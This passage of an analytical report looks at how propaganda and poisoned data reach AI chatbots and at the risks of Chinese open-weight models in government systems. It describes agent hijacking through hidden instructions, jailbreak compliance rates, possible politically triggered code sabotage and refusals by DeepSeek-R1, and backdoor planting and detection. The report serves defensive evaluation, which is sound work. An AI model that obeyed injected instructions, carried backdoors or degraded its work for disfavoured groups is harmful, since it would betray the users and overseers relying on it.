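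The evidence about motive is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project points out that the Pravda sites appeared a few months after ChatGPT. But VIGINUM found that the older sites, some of which predate ChatGPT by nine years, use the same mass copying, so the operators may have just extended a cheap method they already had. Other Russian operators have left better evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's summary of the investigation, *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the company planned imitation encyclopedias and some 200,000 web pages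 for Germany to influence search engines and chatbots. None of this shows what the people who run Pravda want, but it makes it reasonable to suspect that they also aim to influence AI.

### Training data and retrieval

A Pravda article can reach a chatbot's answer through training data or through retrieval, which in this case usually means a web search. Training takes months to affect answers, and nobody can simply delete the article from the finished model. Retrieval can deliver the article on the day it is published, but a company can prevent this by blocking the site. People who write about the network often conflate the two routes, although most of the evidence concerns only one of them.

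| Observation | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Pravda pages are in a public web archive | Developers could have trained on them |
| A model without web search completes an article from its first sentence | The model probably saw the text in training |
| A chatbot links to a Pravda page | Retrieval found the page |
| A chatbot repeats a claim from after its training ended | Retrieval, or the wording of the question, supplied it |
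| A chatbot repeats an older claim and gives no source | Either route, a different publisher, or a guess |

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is the most direct study of the training route. The lab found 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's operators publish a directory of its pages, which makes the site easy for a crawler to copy. Still, 40,000 pages are very few compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release of the archive.

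To find out whether a model had absorbed such material, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a different Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce any of the content the researchers tried from that site. A page's presence in the archive is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned it.

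The test could not cover Pravda because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. DFRLab says that propaganda has already compromised training data. The evidence supports this for RT, but for Pravda it shows only that the articles are available to developers. The lab also cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. It does not show that 250 articles could change a model's account of a war.

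Stronger evidence that state propaganda can work through training comes from China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how state-controlled news affects models, including those made outside the country. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they matched 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, to state-scripted articles or a Communist Party app, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete distinctive state-media phrases at least as readily as ordinary web text. Messing, a co-author, later tested newer models, which completed the phrases at substantially higher rates. Completing a phrase is not the same as endorsing it, and a government that controls a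 country's whole press has far more text in circulation than Pravda does. Still, the study shows that state propaganda can influence models through their training data when there is enough of it.

Some developers already filter for this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. Domain filters miss text that has moved to other sites. In December 2023 VIGINUM saw a user add two Pravda articles as sources to a French Wikipedia entry about the Red Sea, one day after the entry was created. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that such citations were common and also appeared in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A model can learn Pravda's claims from either place without training on pages from a Pravda domain.

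### NewsGuard's audit

The most widely quoted figure about the network, that chatbots repeat its false claims a third of the time, comes from a March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard chose 15 of the 207 false claims it had found on Pravda sites and tested each on ten major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, using three styles of prompt. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the claim. A "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true and asked for details. A "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The audit collected 450 answers in all.

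NewsGuard's analysts classified 48 percent of the answers as debunks, which refuted the claim, and 18 percent as non-responses, such as a statement that the chatbot lacked the information to judge. They classified the remaining 33 percent as misinformation, including answers that repeated the claim with only a caution attached.

The audit does not show that Pravda was the source of that third. The network copies everything from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claims in their original form. Only 56 of the 450 answers, or 12 percent, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and some of those answers refuted it. The audit also does not show that anyone had succeeded in grooming a model through its training data. One chatbot supported a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump with a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard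 published the audit. The article was too recent to have been in the training data, so the chatbot probably retrieved it while answering.

### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English from Manchester and Bern. Because chatbots' answers vary, they asked each question four times in each city, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) confirmed a false claim. Pravda sites were linked in 34 answers (8 percent), and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

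Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The questions about well-known claims produced no links to Pravda. All 34 links came from five narrow questions, such as whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a subject returns whatever exists, which is sometimes propaganda. They argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

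The difference between 33 and 5 percent has several causes. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes that he did, and six of the ten chatbots accepted this premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and required a yes-or-no answer. They used no equivalent of the malign prompts, which made up a third of NewsGuard's test. They also tested fewer chatbots, and did so seven weeks later, when a web search could find NewsGuard's refutations.

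Differences in scoring also explain some of the gap. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, ten described "conflicting reports" and ten called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have classed many of these 20 answers as misinformation. Adding all of them to the 21 that confirmed a claim would bring the rate to about 10 percent, and hedged answers that cited other sources could raise it further. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts. NewsGuard also did not break down its results by prompt style, so nobody outside the company can tell how the chatbots did on neutral questions alone.

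The low average in the Harvard study also hides large differences between chatbots, which matter to anyone who relies on only one. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links to Pravda. On three of the 13 questions, all eight of its answers linked to Pravda, while neither ChatGPT nor Gemini linked to it in all eight answers to any question.

The study is less conclusive about grooming than its title suggests. It observed chatbots with web search, so the links it found are evidence about retrieval. It also came too early to detect much effect through training, because Common Crawl had held only 37 pages from the main English site five months before. Data voids and deliberate flooding are also compatible explanations, since a void explains why a search finds Pravda and the network's volume helps explain why Pravda has a page on the subject. Alyukov and colleagues reason that an operator who wanted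 to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything, but a network that copies everything will fill some gaps without aiming at them. VIGINUM had seen this on Google in 2023, when the French site did not rank near the top for "France Ukraine" but came first for a narrow query about a Palestinian trade union leader.

### Measurements since then

Later studies have used different questions and counted different things. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, tested four chatbots in five languages in late 2025. Russian sources appeared more often when the questions were biased or malicious, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025). The highest number comes from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank,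 which ended every prompt by asking for sources and counted Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and other outlets aligned with any of several governments. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one Russian front group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 31 percent of the answers used the group's claims without naming their source.

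The largest and newest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), describes a system that automatically writes questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each in three styles | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33% |
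| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in The Insider | 300 on the war, some biased or malicious | Citing Russian state-linked media | Nearly 20% |
| FDD, March 2026 | Prompts that demanded sources | Citing state-aligned media of several countries | 57% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one Russian front group | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
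| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 drawn from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

These figures do not form a trend, because no two studies measured the same thing. An answer can cite a source and refute it, and quoting Al Jazeera on a war is very different from repeating an invented story about a bioweapons laboratory. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher rates in earlier work mainly to its small scale. Scale is only part of the explanation, because asking thousands more leading questions would make NewsGuard's figure more precise but not necessarily lower. The source of the questions probably matters more, since Greene and Shapiro's own rate was lower still for questions that did not come from propaganda.

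Their result is still the best available estimate for current models on ordinary questions about Ukraine, and it is reassuring. When models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. None of the three was best on every measure, so the choice of model depends on which risk matters most.

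NewsGuard's own later work also points to less danger than its 2025 audit did. In August 2026 it helped the American broadcaster NPR test chatbots on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A month later, however, Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

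### The first hours of a crisis

None of these studies tested analysts during a fast-moving crisis, so applying their findings to one requires inference. There are good reasons to think the low averages would not hold in such a crisis.

Nearly all the claims in the audits had already been identified as false, and a chatbot with web search can often find the refutation. In the first hours after an event, no refutation exists yet. The questions an officer at the invented crisis desk asks are also narrow, such as whether a particular road is open, and only a handful of pages may mention that road. Such a question is more like the ones on which Copilot linked to Pravda than like a general question about NATO.

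The network publishes quickly enough to fill such a gap. The American Sunlight Project found that 20 of the 100 articles it examined from the network's American site on January 30, 2025, were about the air accident in Washington the night before. The operators also launched a site about Syria soon after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. A model that finished training months earlier has no information about the road today, so the immediate danger comes through retrieval. Training could still matter indirectly by affecting which side's account the model treats as more plausible.

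Suppose a Telegram channel falsely reports that troops have closed the airport road, and several Pravda sites copy the post. The desk's search might return five pages that look like separate reports. Even if the model doesn't accept the claim and only describes "conflicting reports", as ten of the Pravda-linked answers in the Harvard study did, the officer may reasonably choose a longer and more dangerous route.

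Several things could reduce this risk. A major crisis attracts reporters quickly, and a licensed news archive would probably exclude Pravda, though it might include the Russian state agencies that Pravda copies. The desk could block known Pravda addresses, but new ones appear often. It could also have its software group articles by origin, so five copies of one post count as one report. VIGINUM found that the French site names its source at the bottom of each article, which would make grouping fairly easy as long as the operators keep doing it.

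The desk would also need to judge answers differently from the audits. NewsGuard did not count "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a success, because the claims in its test were known to be false. An hour after an event, however, that may be the only honest answer. A ministry could replay a past crisis, giving the system only the articles available at each hour, and record how often it answered that it lacked enough information.

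## Chinese open-weight models in other countries' systems

The operators of the Pravda network have to get their text past crawlers, filters and search engines before it can affect a model. The company that trains a model can shape it directly, because it chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. A growing number of users outside China download open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and run them on their own machines, often without any contact with the maker.

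### What a download changes

Airbnb, the short-term rental company, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Alibaba cannot switch these copies off and does not receive the messages. The two US House committees that investigated Airbnb warn strongly against Chinese models but accept that running one on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

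How well downloading a model protects against observation depends on what the model is connected to. A file of parameters cannot open a network connection, but an agent built on it can if the agent's developers let it send email or run programs.

A maker can still withhold the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, notes that new licenses for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, and that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. A user could therefore lose access because of a decision by its own government or by China's.

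Replacing a free model can also be slow. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it might need six months to replace one particular Chinese model embedded in a larger system. A likely reason for such delays, described by Cesarano and Monperrus, is that developers write instructions to suit one model's behavior and build other software around the format of its answers. No tool tracks these connections, and even an equally capable replacement may break them.

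As with the crisis desk's fallback model, whatever the maker trained in, on purpose or by accident, arrives with the file.

### From base model to product

Few organizations use a downloaded model unchanged. They usually fine-tune a general-purpose base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own field. They may then publish the result under a new name, and someone else may fine-tune that version or build it into a product. The crisis desk might buy a "diplomatic assistant" from a local company without learning that it began as a Qwen model. The House committees consider this worse than the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, because such a model is harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a tower.

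Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how far unsafe models spread in this way. They started with 16,977 models that a security database had flagged on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub, software packages, the records of fine-tuned versions and the small public applications that Hugging Face hosts.

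| Where flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The study did not sort models by country, and its flags concern harmful code or hidden structures in a model's files, not political slant. A mention in code also does not prove that anyone runs the model. The most frequently mentioned model is a dummy that Hugging Face uses to test software.

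A small sentiment classifier, the most widely used flagged model apart from dummies, shows how flagged models spread. Users had downloaded it more than 655,000 times, although scanners warned that opening its file could run hidden code. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. Changing the format can remove code hidden in the file but does not change the learned parameters, so any backdoor or slant in them could have passed to all 24 models. Fine-tuning might weaken either, though Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors survived extensive training on clean data.

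Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed how 1,156 program files from 817 projects used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check on where the model came from. Some developers had turned on a setting that lets a model's publisher run code on the user's machine. Models can carry malicious code. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported in February 2024 that about 100 models on Hugging Face did.

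The count of 419 derived models is a minimum, because the researchers traced ancestry through a label that publishers fill in themselves and can leave blank to hide a model's origin. Signed records of ancestry could make missing labels easier to notice.

Even when a model's full lineage is known, it may not come from a single country. In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on answers extracted from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and of using proxy networks to get around access restrictions. If the agencies are right, a ministry that downloads a Qwen or DeepSeek model also depends indirectly on American models, whose makers never agreed to supply it.

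### How many people use them, and how good they are

No one has a reliable count of the systems that contain Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese model developer, so sales figures don't include their use. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. The investigation also covered Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three firms used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These are large companies with many users, but a sample of three companies chosen by investigators is not enough to estimate market share.

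Download counts are not a much better measure of use, because one downloaded copy can serve millions of customers or none. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, found that downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But CAISI also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it was released that November, had only a tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek-R1 had a month after its own release.

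Measuring capability is easier. To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses a method developed for school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The analysts find the values that best fit all the results, then look for the date when the leading American models had the same ability as the Chinese one. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

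DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate differed largely because it used different tests. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44 and 78. A developer can train for public tests, even unintentionally, but not for ones it has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results.

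The gap has since looked smaller on some tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model, released in June, level with a GPT model from the previous December. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of designing web pages and similar software, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But it trailed American models when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

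By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced five months earlier. The House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer lag for the same model. The exact lag matters little to the buyer of a decision-support system, because summarizing reports rarely requires the newest model, and Chinese models are often cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the nearest American equivalent on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs.

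### What the government evaluations found

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three versions of DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The most relevant result for decision support concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure version were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. An outsider could exploit this weakness in a crisis desk's software without any help from DeepSeek.

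When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek version answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This weakness matters more to potential victims of crime than to a ministry whose own staff write the prompts. The House report mixes the danger from criminals who use a model with the danger to institutions that adopt it. It describes attacks on South Korean banks by someone who reportedly used a DeepSeek model, but forbidding a bank to use DeepSeek would not stop an attacker from using it.

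Later results show how quickly a verdict on one model goes out of date.

| Model and date of results | Capability | Security or political slant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Well behind the best US model in software and cyber tasks | 12 times the US rate of hijacking; four times as many misleading party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in English |
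| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Level with a US model from December 2025 | No successful hijacking by public attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models on cyber tasks | Did not refuse to develop attacks |

CAISI tried 31 published hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that invents new attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task. Still, a buyer who had read only the DeepSeek results would have badly misjudged GLM-5.2, which was released nine months later.

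CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own servers. Its results are therefore relevant to a ministry that would do the same, but much less so to one using services run by Chinese companies. In the security tests that included GLM-5.2, the American models also had the extra filters that their makers supply with the public versions. The tests therefore compared the whole product a customer would get, and a ministry could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

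CAISI is part of the US government, which is another reason to treat its findings with care. The announcement of its DeepSeek results quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that do not support that argument, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

The results on political slant depended heavily on language. CAISI measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points a model agreed with when asked about their subjects. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that tested it only in English would have missed most of the slant.

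Deliberate censorship is a plausible cause, since Chinese developers have to satisfy their government. Some of the slant could also be unintended. Waight and colleagues showed that state media in the training text affect models made outside China too.

### Political words and insecure code

In a test published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike examined whether politically sensitive words would make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure computer code. Its researchers ran the original model on their own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. They combined 50 programming tasks with 121 contexts, such as where a customer was based, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests to each model they tested. Another AI model then judged the security of the code.

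When requests contained no sensitive words, 19 percent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2 percent when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this rise of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50 percent, which makes it sound larger. DeepSeek-R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its written reasoning.

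The refusals occurred with no connection to DeepSeek, so they must come from the model's parameters, and any product built on the model could inherit them. The result for Tibet is less certain because each context had only 250 answers, and with 121 contexts some rates would be high by chance. Even if the words had no effect and the answers were independent, the highest rate would be around 25 percent. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the increase, though probably not all of it.

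One explanation is that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage work for groups the party dislikes. CrowdStrike considered this unlikely and suggested the behavior was a side effect of censorship training. A model trained to associate certain names with something bad may also perform worse on unrelated work that mentions them. A third possibility is that any unusual political detail makes the model perform worse. Researchers could test this by giving the model equally unusual details with no connection to Chinese politics, such as a separatist movement in Europe.

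The kind of flaw would also help distinguish sabotage from accident. A saboteur would want flaws that are easy to exploit and hard to notice, perhaps the same one each time. Missing password checks scattered across different programs look more like poor work. Either would harm a customer in Tibet, but the remedy would differ, since a developer could correct an accident once someone reported it.

CrowdStrike tested programming, so its results do not show whether a summary of events in Tibet would contain more errors than one of events in Peru. A ministry could test this by giving the model pairs of reports that differ only in the names of places and groups, then having officials compare the summaries without knowing which names the originals used.

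### What testing can establish

In an ordinary behavioral test, the tester gives a model a sample of tasks and counts the failures. If the model makes no errors in n independent tasks, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate on tasks of that kind is below roughly 3/n, or about 0.1 percent after 3,000 clean answers. This is useful evidence about everyday work, but it gives no protection against a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a trigger that the test tasks are unlikely to contain. Even a tester who knows the trigger can miss the backdoor, because the trigger may work only rarely, as Hu and colleagues found with the rare string.

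Testers can also search for the trigger. If they suspect it is a phrase that occurs naturally, such as an embassy's name, they can change one word of the prompt at a time and look for sudden differences in the answers, much as CrowdStrike did. Testers can't search this way for an arbitrary string of characters, because there are far too many possibilities to try.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, found a way around this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their method exploits the tendency of models to memorize the examples that taught them a backdoor. It has three steps:

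1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally opens a conversation and lets it continue many times. A poisoned model often reproduces pieces of the poisoned examples.
2. Software collects fragments that recur in these outputs and treats them as possible triggers.
3. The scanner puts each fragment into ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a backdoor inside the model. With a real trigger, the model's attention concentrates on the trigger and its output becomes unusually predictable.

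The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it sets off. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers from most of a smaller group of models that had learned to write insecure code.

These are good results for the kind of backdoor that the team tested. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading Chinese models have. They had also learned the backdoor after pretraining, and memorization may be harder to exploit when a model learns the backdoor during pretraining on trillions of tokens. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that shifted the tone of summaries about one country would be harder to find. The scanner also requires the model's parameters, so a customer can use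 it on a downloaded model but not on a hosted one, which makes an open-weight Chinese model easier to audit in this respect than a closed American one.

Better scanners will not remove the problem entirely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can build some backdoors that no practical test will find. The proof concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as a system that approves or rejects loans. Their first construction uses a digital signature, the technique computers use to check that a software update comes from its publisher. Only someone with a secret key can create a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one.

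The attacker starts with an honest classifier f and adds a signature check. The new classifier treats small details of an input x, such as the last digits of the numbers in a loan application, as a possible signature s on the rest of the input, m. It then answers as follows:

- if s is a valid signature on m, it gives the answer the attacker wants;
- otherwise, it gives f(x).

An attacker with the secret key can adjust those details to get any application approved. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, and cryptographers believe that forging one would take an impossible amount of computing. Running more tests or comparing the suspect model's answers with a clean copy's therefore does not help.

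This first result covers people who can only ask the model questions and see its answers. Someone who opened the file might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction stays hidden even from an expert who has the complete model and its training data. It applies only to certain simple networks in which training leaves a layer of random numbers unchanged. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The proof depends on the assumption that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

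The theorem therefore rules out a universal test that could certify any model as free of backdoors by querying it. It does not show that existing Chinese models contain such backdoors, or that a scanner cannot find cruder ones like those in Microsoft's experiments. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the finished model, unlike a stranger who plants text on the web. Users may still be able to disable a backdoor they cannot detect. Making small random changes to an input before giving it to the model may destroy the signature, although this is easier with a photograph's pixels than with a report's words.

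### Exclusion by origin or testing for everyone

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek without waiting for better tests. Texas banned it from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia removed it from federal government systems a few days later. The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to bar AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, from its systems. Bans on the DeepSeek app are simple to justify because the app sends users' questions to servers in China. That reason does not apply to downloaded copies of the models, so banning the models themselves requires a different justification.

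The best argument for such a ban is that if nobody can show a model is free of hidden behavior, a buyer has to consider who trained it and what could make them plant something. A Chinese developer works under a government that can secretly demand its cooperation, and that government would gain most from a failure in a foreign ministry or military headquarters during a crisis. A model that passes every test in peacetime could still contain a trigger meant for such a crisis. The buyer loses little by choosing another supplier at the start. The House committees recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment because American carriers kept buying it after the first warning in 2012. A ban is also easy for a procurement officer to apply, whereas few small agencies could run Microsoft's scanner.

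The argument for a ban is weaker for products whose lineage nobody has recorded. A rule that names DeepSeek may miss a version that an American company has fine-tuned and renamed. A supplier that expects to lose a contract over its model's origin also has a reason not to disclose it. To work, a ban would have to require suppliers to disclose their models' complete lineage and set a limit on how much Chinese ancestry is allowed. A model trained on the outputs of Qwen, which had itself been trained on Claude's outputs, would be hard to classify.

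Supporters of testing every model can point out that a model's origin is a poor guide to the faults testers have found. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 both come from China, yet they differed greatly in their resistance to hijacking. The flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced were dangerous because of what was in their files, regardless of who had published them. Poisoned web pages can enter an American company's training data as easily as a Chinese one's. A ministry that excludes Chinese models and trusts the rest without testing is still exposed to other attackers. Testing also gives developers a reason to fix weaknesses, since a ban based on nationality would exclude their models even after the fixes.

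Testing takes considerable resources because new versions appear every few months, fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, and each test has to cover the user's own languages and tasks. A clean result means only that the testers found nothing. Neither CAISI's evaluations nor CrowdStrike's experiment reported a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model, which is mildly reassuring, but few of the tests were designed to find one.

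For most countries, nearly every capable model is foreign. The United States can exclude Chinese models and still choose among several domestic suppliers. The crisis desk's ministry has no domestic supplier of comparable quality, so its realistic alternative to a downloaded Chinese model may be a hosted American one, whose supplier can observe its use and withdraw it. The safer choice depends on the task. A tested Chinese model poses little risk when translating public news articles on a disconnected machine, because a mistranslation has limited consequences and staff can check a sample. The case for excluding Chinese models is much stronger for advice on a dispute to which China is a party, because a hidden trigger would be most valuable there and a subtle slant hardest to notice.

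The desk could also give the same documents to two models from different developers and have an officer examine any disagreement. An answer altered by a backdoor in one model would then escape review only if the other model happened to give the same answer. The desk would first need to confirm that neither model was a fine-tuned version of the other under a new name.

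## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Bans on Chinese models rest partly on the fear that a supplier could plant hidden behavior in them. In 2026 the Pentagon made a related argument against an American company, Anthropic, when it declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered the removal of its language model, Claude. Claude was the language model in Maven and the only one the military's classified systems relied on. The episode is a rare measure of how long a large user needs to replace a model. It also led two federal courts to examine what a supplier can still do to a model after handing it over.

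### Two contractual limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude held the highest security certifications for unclassified cloud systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

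The usage policy for the Pentagon's partners was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and launches a strike by itself.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such a clause.

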